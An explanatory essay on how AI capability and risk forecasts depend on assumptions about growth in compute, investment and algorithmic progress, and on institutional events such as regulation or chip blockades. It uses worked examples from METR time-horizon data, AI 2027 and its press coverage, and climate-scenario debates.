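# Stating Growth and Institutional Assumptions in AI Risk Forecasts

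## What a forecast of AI capability or risk takes for granted

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) describe what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or the harm that may follow. Governments, companies and investors use these forecasts to plan. The forecasts rest partly on technical evidence and partly on assumptions, often unstated, about money, computing power and research, and about what governments, companies and markets will do in the meantime.

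A forecaster might predict that AI will do month-long software projects by 2028, probably by extrapolating from how fast AI systems have improved at software work. That trend can continue only if investors keep paying for larger data centres and chip makers keep filling them. The forecast also requires that no war cuts off the supply of chips, that no court or legislature halts the training of new systems, and that the companies able to build such a system choose to do so. A *growth assumption* is an assumption about how fast an input such as investment will grow, and for how long. An *institutional assumption* is an assumption about what governments, companies, courts, markets or states in conflict will do.

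Some forecasters state this assumption explicitly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that they largely assume "the current trajectory of investment, scaling, and improvement will persist". They also list what could end that trajectory: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. They do not work out in detail what would happen if it ended, so any date taken from the review depends on the assumption that it continues.

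### From a trend to a date

The phrase "month-long" refers to a scale based on how long tasks take skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues, most of them at the AI testing organisation METR, timed skilled people on software and research tasks. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to the length of the task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A month of work is 167 hours on this scale.

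*Doubling time* is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly what Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, a horizon of one hour becomes two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Growing from there to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or some 46 months, which gives a date near the start of 2029 (Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate is mid-2029). Daniel Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months for the current trend in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. With four months, the same calculation gives mid-2027.

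Both calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant, and this is their growth assumption. *Compute* is the computing power that companies use to develop and train AI systems. They usually count it in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs, so twice as many chips running for the same time supply roughly twice the compute. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that achieves the same performance with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, which would let a company match last year's model with less than a third of the compute.

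The same three researchers modelled how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projection, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would on the unbroken trend. At 80 per cent success the delay is seven years.

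The 2029 and 2033 forecasts differ only in the path of spending they assume. The model also assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues state openly, that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on the labour of human or AI researchers. Newer evidence casts doubt on this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. If the estimate is anywhere near right, 2033 is probably too late even for a world in which spending slows.

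The invented forecast also needs to define "do". Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make real repairs to METR's own code, so the amount of work in a "month" depends heavily on who does it. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening. Someone who extrapolates the benchmark and someone who pictures a project at their own firm may be forecasting different events. The phrase "by 2028" is also ambiguous by a year, and here it means by the end of 2028.

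### Two dates without a disagreement

A single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. A *probability distribution* spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible dates, so much for 2027, so much for 2028 and so on, until the shares add up to 100 per cent. The *median* is the date that splits this belief in half: the event is as likely to come before it as after it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland was mid-2030. (An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up.)

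A *condition* is something a forecaster takes as given, such as "no deliberate slowdown", meaning that no company or government decides to develop AI more slowly than it could. A *conditional forecast*, such as "If the drivers don't strike, the parcel will come on Thursday", applies only if its conditions hold. In an *unconditional forecast*, the forecaster has already allowed for the chance that any condition fails. For example, someone who has considered how likely a strike is might say, "The parcel will probably come on Friday."

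Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Tom, agree about everything. Both assign the same year-by-year chances in the invented forecast, provided nothing interrupts development. Both also see a 30 per cent chance of an interruption early in 2027, such as a blockade that cuts off advanced chips, and think it would delay the arrival by three years. Ruth leaves the blockade out of her forecast, but Tom includes it.

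| Month-long software projects arrive | Ruth, if nothing interrupts | Tom, blockade counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 14% |
| 2028 | 40% | 28% |
| 2029 | 20% | 14% |
| 2030 | 10% | 13% |
| 2031 or later | 10% | 31% |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 60% | 42% |
| Median | 2028 | 2029 |

If a journalist asked, Ruth would say that AI will probably do month-long projects by 2028, and Tom would say that it probably won't. But each would accept every figure in the other's column. They would have something to argue about only if, for instance, Ruth put the chance of a blockade at 5 per cent.

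In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that they had not made clear whether their forecast dates allowed for slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had implied that the dates did, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now make forecasts "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

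That admission bears on the two medians from April, which were two years apart. A reader asked beneath the post why they differed. Kokotajlo and Lifland did view the evidence differently, with Kokotajlo putting the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. But readers could not tell whether one of them had also counted slowdowns that the other left out.

By November the group stated the condition next to its headline result. All its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance somewhat under 50 per cent, makes a similar reservation in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), saying that the dates move later if companies or governments pace or pause development. The November wording still leaves unclear whether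 the forecast excludes or accounts for a blockade of chip exports, which could slow AI development without anyone deciding to develop it more slowly.

### From capability to harm

A *capability forecast* is about what AI systems can do, while a *risk forecast* is about the harm that follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts the standard definition of *risk*, which usually covers the sources of risk, the events they may lead to, the consequences and the likelihood. A capability is at most a source. To turn the invented example into a risk forecast, one would have to write something like "by 2030, attackers using AI that can do month-long software projects will have caused more than $100 billion of damage". The forecaster then also needs a view on who gets access to such systems, what those people want, how well the targets defend themselves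 and how quickly they recover.

Knowing when a capability will appear gives only a rough idea of when it will cause harm. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains followed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Some harms do not require wide deployment, because a dangerous capability can matter even when very few people have it.

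Institutions matter to a risk forecast in two ways. They affect how fast AI develops, by funding it, racing, regulating or pausing. They also affect how well a society prevents or absorbs harm.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, illustrates the effect of speed with a set of numbers, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period of most rapid progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper represents this regime as a pause, during which compute stands still and safety research continues at its usual rate. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimates of the actual risk, and the paper also runs its calculations with 25 per cent in place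 of 75. In this scenario, a slower pace lowers the risk because it leaves more time for safety work, so a forecaster who expects people to waste that time should not lower their risk estimate by as much.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on prevention from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years in three anonymous rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings between rounds. They rated each risk both under "business as usual", in which organisations and governments keep up their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI, and with pragmatic mitigations in place. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in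 losses. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including AI with dangerous capabilities, which was at 21.5 per cent under business as usual.

These percentages are averages of expert belief, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and have no track record of accuracy. The comparison is still useful because the experts, the risks and the period stay the same and only the safeguards change. Both sets of figures are conditional, so producing one unconditional number requires an estimate of how likely the mitigations are. Such figures can be compared with others only if "catastrophic" means the same thing in each. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million fatalities as its example.

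A single law can affect both capability and risk forecasts. If a legislature requires outside testing before release, the tests delay new systems and also catch some of their faults. A forecaster who changes the date of a capability because of the law, but not the chance of harm after release, has counted only one of these effects. Other measures barely affect the pace of development. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists several that governments have taken, including mandatory reporting of serious incidents, updated national risk registers and incident response plans. A risk forecast should account for these measures even where the matching capability forecast can ignore them.

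### Who makes the forecasts, and who acts on them

Research groups such as METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project measure trends and build models on them. Survey panels produce other forecasts, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus gather predictions from many volunteers and score them. In early 2026 the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was about 2033. Company leaders also publish forecasts. Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from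 50 to 65 per cent. Official bodies contribute documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* and national risk assessments.

Metaculus and the AI Futures Project treat interruptions to AI development differently. Metaculus scores forecasts against what happens, so wars and new laws can affect a forecaster's score even if the forecaster didn't consider them. The AI Futures Project now leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. Some of the gap between a Metaculus date and one of the group's dates may therefore come from this difference in assumptions.

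Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well different groups forecast AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This counts in the companies' favour, but nothing stopped AI development for long in those 18 months, so ignoring interruptions did not make a forecast less accurate.

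The people who act on forecasts include officials, investors, research funders and the AI companies themselves. Several companies have frameworks that call for stricter safety measures once a system shows a particular dangerous capability, and they can use a forecast to estimate how soon those measures must be ready. Investors and technology firms commit capital based on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues consider this circular, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that announce the earliest dates, so their spending is weak independent evidence for those dates. The growth assumption behind the invented forecast therefore depends in part on how many investors believe such forecasts.

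Officials have used forecasts less, and Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to the form of the forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a given decision would raise or lower that chance. The review therefore recommends conditional questions, such as how a projected date would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

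## Choosing between a scenario, a projection and a probability

Suppose the minister asks three advisers about the invented forecast that AI will do month-long software projects by 2028. The first writes a scenario in which an American company finishes such a system in October 2028 and a foreign intelligence service copies it by Christmas. The second projects METR's trend forward and finds that the time horizon will reach a month of work around the start of 2029 if it keeps doubling every seven months. The third estimates a 60 per cent probability that such a system will arrive by the end of 2028.

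The story is a *scenario*, a consistent account of one way events could go, and it need not have a probability attached. The extended trend is a *projection*, the result a model gives if stated inputs follow a stated path, with no claim that they will. The 60 per cent is a *probabilistic forecast*. It states how likely an outcome is by a given date, and anyone can score it afterwards.

Scenarios, projections and probabilities go wrong in different ways. Someone who writes a scenario claims only that its events could happen together, so a critic has to find a contradiction or a step that nobody would or could take. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes such a flaw in a draft by the AI Futures Project, which also published the paper. In the draft, the United States and China agree to pause AI development early on. Each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, but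 much of the technology for that did not exist yet, so the writers added a crash programme to develop it. If no such pause happens, the scenario will not have been wrong, unless the writers also claimed that the pause was likely.

A projection fails when the inputs follow the assumed path but the result differs. Whitfill and colleagues project a one-month horizon in 2033, based on OpenAI's own projection of its spending. Reaching that horizon in 2030 would mean something in their model is wrong if spending had slowed as projected, but the model could still be sound if OpenAI had spent much more.

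A single miss rarely refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives 60 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 60 of them should happen, and it takes a record of that kind to show whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable. A single miss counts for more when the probability is near 0 or 100 per cent. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6 per cent, and the arrival of such a system by then would cast considerable doubt on that estimate. The author first had to define "powerful AI" more precisely, because Anthropic's own prediction was too vague to prove true or false.

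They also help with different decisions. The story lets officials rehearse who would notice the theft and who would have the authority to respond. The projection lets them see how far the date moves when an input changes, for example if companies build half as many data centres. Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost also requires a probability. If training cyber defenders costs £10 million now and would save £50 million if such systems arrive by the end of 2028, the training is worth its cost when the chance of arrival is above 20 per cent. Ruth's 60 per cent and Tom's 42 per cent would both justify the training, but a forecast of 10 per cent would not.

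### How detail lowers the odds

Each step in the adviser's story could have an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| A company builds the system by the end of 2028 | 80% |
| It uses the system internally for months before release | 64% |
| A foreign intelligence service copies it | 51% |
| Criminals obtain the copy and attack payment networks | 41% |
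| The damage exceeds $100 billion | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a 33 per cent chance. A reader could therefore find every step likely and still reasonably put the odds at two to one against the whole. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

The ending is more likely than the story, because other paths can lead to it. Criminals might build a similar system themselves, or use one that a company has released. If there is a 20 per cent chance of $100 billion in damage even when a step in the story fails, the total chance is the story's 33 per cent plus a fifth of the remaining 67, or about 46 per cent. Critics of a scenario often refute a step and think that they have refuted the danger. The blog Forecasting AI Futures describes both camps in the AI debate doing this. One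 side pictures a specific disaster and the other a specific happy outcome, and each easily refutes the other's story. It is harder to work out how many of all the possible paths end badly.

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but tends to make it more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although relations could also have been suspended without an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project warns its writers about a related effect, the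 *simulation heuristic*, in which people rate events as more likely when they can easily picture them. Someone who has spent months writing a scenario can picture it very easily, and so may overestimate its probability.

There are too many possible scenarios to write them all out. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, cites a paper by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 features of the future, such as who leads AI development and how fast AI spreads. The possible values of these features combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The average probability of a scenario is below one in fifteen million, so an author needs a reason other than probability for choosing one. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to pick out four scenarios that represented clusters of answers.

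### How people read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a dated story in which AI automates programming in 2027, then automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its endings, AI kills everyone around 2030. Lifland, one of those colleagues, said in an interview for the podcast AXRP's *50* (2026) that the group wrote it because they thought there were no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. It was widely read, including by the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

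*AI 2027* describes events happening earlier than its authors expected. On publication day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the other authors had later medians. They kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

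The most likely year for a technology to arrive (the mode) can fall years before the median, because a war or a strict new law can delay a technology by much more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to arrival in 2027, 16 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029 and 10 per cent to 2030, and spreads the remaining 42 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the technology arrives later, and the median falls in 2030. A scenario that follows the most likely course at each point will probably leave out all the interruptions, since each is unlikely on its own.

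The opening page of *AI 2027* does little to clarify whether it offers a scenario, a projection or a probability. It begins with "We predict", about the general impact of superhuman AI, and then presents the scenario as the authors' "best guess" about what that might look like, while acknowledging that the story is one of many possible futures. Elsewhere the group has called it "a descriptive forecast". The AI 2027 website, describing role-playing exercises that the authors run, gives April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments start to consider extreme measures. The later part of the story, including the superintelligence and the extinction, therefore depends mostly on institutional assumptions in which the authors had much less confidence.

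In December 2025 the group published a new model of AI progress that gave later dates, and journalists reported this as a delay. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The same article quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", which is a reason to doubt any delay measured from 2027.

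The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which records both forecasters' medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI that at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table treats a year given on its own as the middle of that year, as the group does.

| | Median, April 2025 | Median, January 2026 | Actual change | Change if counted from mid-2027 |
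|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

The headlines were right that the forecasters had moved their estimates later, but comparing an old mode with a new median overstates Kokotajlo's revision by one year and Lifland's by four. Most of Kokotajlo's change also came before December, since his median had already reached the end of 2029 in August.

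Several newspapers also wrongly presented a projection as Kokotajlo's view. The website for the new model displayed dates calculated from Lifland's median value for each input, and these differed even from Lifland's own forecast. He put AGI about 1.5 years earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Using the median of every input does not necessarily give the median result. Suppose research has two independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking six. The median for each stage is one year, and adding the medians gives two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36 per cent, so the median total is seven years.

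The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues also mixes up the dates, as newspapers did. A footnote says that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, citing the AI Futures Project's clarification. But the project's record has his median at 2027 only until January 2025. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers who checked it missed this error.

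The group points out that it emphasised its uncertainty several times in the original, and it has since added an explanation to the foreword. A short label at the top of the first page would have served readers better. It might have read:

> This is a scenario. We set it in 2027 because the lead author considers that year the most likely, but our median dates run from 2028 to the early 2030s. Up to April 2027 the story is close to a prediction. After that it depends on government decisions that we cannot predict with any confidence.

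A label like this would not have stopped every bad headline, but it would have given a careful journalist the right number to compare with the next one. Coverage from a single small news site offers some evidence that a qualification reaches the public when the forecaster makes it part of the claim. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity by the end of 2030 is about that of a coin toss. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, kept the condition in the full headline and the first sentence.

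### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The label above gives median dates but no probability for the story itself. Official scenarios raise the same issue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, draws on scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stalled to accelerating progress. An official who reads such a list will want to know whether a stall is as likely as an acceleration. If the list gives no probabilities, many readers will supply their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

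Climate scientists have disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that officials need some idea of how likely serious warming is to decide how much to spend on avoiding it, and that if experts refuse to estimate the probabilities, people who know less will do so instead.

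The IPCC's range for warming by 2100, 1.4 to 5.8 degrees, shows how much the choice matters. A reader who treats every temperature in that range as equally likely will put the chance of more than 5 degrees at 18 per cent. A reader who assumes that the middle is most likely, with likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at either end, will put it at 7 per cent. Both probabilities come from the readers' own assumptions rather than from climate scientists.

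Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can rerun a century of population growth, politics and invention, which also depend on one another. They argued that a number based on expert opinion would look like a scientific result, and readers would forget how uncertain it was.

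Their case is even stronger when the forecast can change the outcome. Emissions depend on choices that people make partly in response to what they expect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It became a target that chip makers planned around because each feared falling behind the others. An estimate of how likely an AI race is could similarly help to start one, or frighten governments into preventing it.

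Still, this doesn't justify leaving probabilities out altogether, because people can make useful estimates about one-off events. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting platforms have a strong record on well-specified questions about the near future. The record on AI is weaker. Convergence Analysis cites a study of a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which the forecasters only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different AI questions found better results. That is a good reason to give a wide range, such as "between 5 and 25 per cent", and to say that it comes from judgement. An official can at least see from such a range that the scenario shouldn't be treated as the expected future.

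RCP8.5, a later climate scenario, shows how people can misread a scenario that comes without even a rough indication of its likelihood. Researchers developed it as the highest of four pathways, with very high emissions. Many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual", as though it described what would happen without new climate policies. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They asked researchers who use it to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

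Schneider's supporters can say that the missing probabilities made this misreading possible. Grübler and Nakicenovic's supporters can answer that the phrase "unlikely worst case" would have prevented it without any numbers. Both points seem right to me, but "unlikely" is itself a rough probability, so using the phrase concedes most of what Schneider wanted.

### Planning with scenarios

In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time on probabilities and to treat AGI forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes a long time to prepare for. The review recommends planning for AGI in the same way, including for its arrival within a few years. It also suggests deciding in advance which observations should prompt a rethink,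 such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own.

Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates, along with forecasts of economic impact, as the least robust evidence they reviewed. Some preparations are useful whatever the date. For example, a government will need staff who can test AI systems whether the date turns out to be 2028 or 2038.

But calling a scenario "plausible" is still a judgement about its probability, even without a number. Officials who can prepare for only five of fifty contingencies have to rank them somehow, and the review itself concedes that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precautionary spending. Timing matters too. In 2024 exercises described in the review, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Officials can often avoid arguing over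 whether a probability is 42 or 60 per cent, as with the training for cyber defenders, but they do need to know whether it is above 20 per cent.

Answers to the conditional questions that the review recommends are easy to misread. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack by 2030 at 15 per cent if Congress passes a strict AI law next year, and at 10 per cent if it doesn't. The forecasters probably expect Congress to pass such a law only after a frightening incident, which would be a sign that AI had become more dangerous. An official who missed this might conclude that the law causes attacks. To learn what the law would do, the official should ask the forecasters to compare two worlds that are alike up to the vote.

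The AI Futures Project uses scenarios to test policies rather than to prepare for events. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone who proposes a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each company and government is still acting in its own interests. These questions reveal problems in many proposals. "Beat China to AGI" leaves open what the United States would do with its lead during the year before China caught up. Retraining displaced office workers helps only if AI doesn't soon take the jobs they are retraining for.

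The result depends heavily on who picks the scenario. One of the group's examples, a law making AI developers liable for harm, achieves little in *AI 2027*, where a company racing a Chinese rival has to decide within weeks whether to shut down a system it doesn't trust. The same law could do a lot of good in a slower scenario where criminals misuse AI and courts have time to act. The group accepts this, and asks people who defend a modest policy to consider how much they had to change the future they expect to make the policy matter.

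Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that governments do not reliably follow their interests, as recent American tariffs and export controls show. A scenario in which every state acts sensibly may therefore be a poor test of a policy that has to survive impulsive leaders. The group thinks the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one story, and it recommends policies that would also work in many others.

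The same test applies to the group's July 2026 proposal, which Axios describes as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. A sceptic can ask what each company or country would gain by abandoning the plan in any year before 2040. The date is a goal, so a journalist who compared it with 2027 and reported a thirteen-year postponement would repeat the previous winter's mistake.

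### Which claim fits which question

Scenarios and probabilities work best in sequence, with scenarios first. A policy that succeeds in every scenario can be chosen without a forecast. But as Convergence Analysis points out, most policies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone then has to judge which group is more likely. The scenarios also show which questions are worth forecasting. If a plan to protect payment networks fails only when a foreign state steals the AI system, the useful forecast is the chance of that theft.

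It helps to consider scenarios in combination, because a forecaster who weighs each factor separately can miss how one changes the effect of another. Convergence Analysis gives the example of pairing each of three dates for AGI with each of three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Most people would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but if safety turned out to be easy, some might prefer the earlier date because the benefits would come sooner.

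The choice of claim should follow from what the person asking intends to do with the answer.

| Question | Claim to ask for | What the author should add |
|---|---|---|
| Would our plan work if this happened? | Scenario | Why they chose this path, and whether they expect events to move faster or slower |
| How far would the date move if spending halved? | Projection | The assumed path of each input, and where it comes from |
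| Is it worth paying to be ready by 2028? | Probabilistic forecast | A definition of the event, a deadline and any conditions |
| Which of these two policies should we adopt? | Several scenarios, then a conditional forecast for each policy | What stays the same between the two forecasts |

The minister's question about month-long software projects belongs in the third row if the budget is still undecided, and in the first row if the budget is settled and the officials have never practised for a theft. If a document doesn't make clear what kind of claim a date is, the reader should treat the date as part of a scenario and ask the author for a median before planning around it.

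## Stating how fast the inputs are assumed to grow

To work out how far a forecast date would move if spending halved, a reader needs to know what the forecast assumes about spending. A complete growth assumption has five parts: the input, its growth rate, the period of past data behind that rate, how long the rate is assumed to last, and what would end it sooner. "Compute keeps growing" includes only the input. "The compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, its average rate up to 2024, until the end of 2028, unless new data centres have to wait for power" includes all five, so a critic can point to the part that looks wrong.

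The assumed duration of growth matters because no input can grow exponentially for long. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would be about a thousand times larger after five years and a million times larger after ten, and that growth would need funding.

### The inputs and their recent rates

Investment pays for most of the other inputs, and revenue is one sign of how much companies will be able to invest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold, because four quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Todd thinks this is unlikely to last, because there isn't enough compute available and Anthropic can raise its prices only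 so far. Quoting the 81-fold rate without saying that it comes from three months of growth would badly mislead readers.

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite this estimate and find that OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as the training of finished models, has also grown exponentially since 2018. In one calculation, they assume that training takes only a tenth of that total. A forecaster has to say which compute is growing, because a company can shift chips from experiments to training for a year or two without buying more.

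A company can turn its money into compute only if it can get enough chips and power. If its spending triples every year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations as the year before, its compute grows 4.2-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues assume that calculations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, and they set no separate limit on chips or power. Anyone who does the same should check how much electricity the assumed growth would need. Suppose a company trains on 100 megawatts, its compute grows fourfold a year, and its chips do 40 per cent more calculations per unit of energy each year. Its power use then grows about 2.9-fold a year and passes 2,300 megawatts after three years, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If no site could have that much power by then, the assumed growth in compute has to end sooner.

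Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody can count it directly. Whitfill and colleagues infer it from the growth in the time horizon that compute doesn't explain. They estimate 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At the low end, a company could match last year's model with half the compute, and at the high end with a thirty-seventh. The interval belongs next to the estimate because many forecasts would give very different dates at the two ends.

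Different measures of AI's contribution to research give very different numbers, even for a single company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions the coding tools alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as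 before.

These figures can all be right, because a programmer who writes eight times as much code may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. A forecaster who assumes that "AI makes research eight times faster" has treated the amount of code written as a measure of research progress.

| Input | Recent rate | Period behind it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, judged by revenue | 4.7-fold a year | 2025 | Customers stop spending more, or companies have no compute left to sell |
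| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year | Up to 2024 | Costs outgrow what investors will pay |
| Chips and power | Enough to supply the assumed compute | Same as compute | A chip shortage, or a long wait for power |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.5-fold a year (2 to 37) | 2019–2025 | Ideas become harder to find |
| AI's contribution to research | Most of a doubling in the pace of progress at one company | Since October 2025 | Researchers have to wait for experiments |

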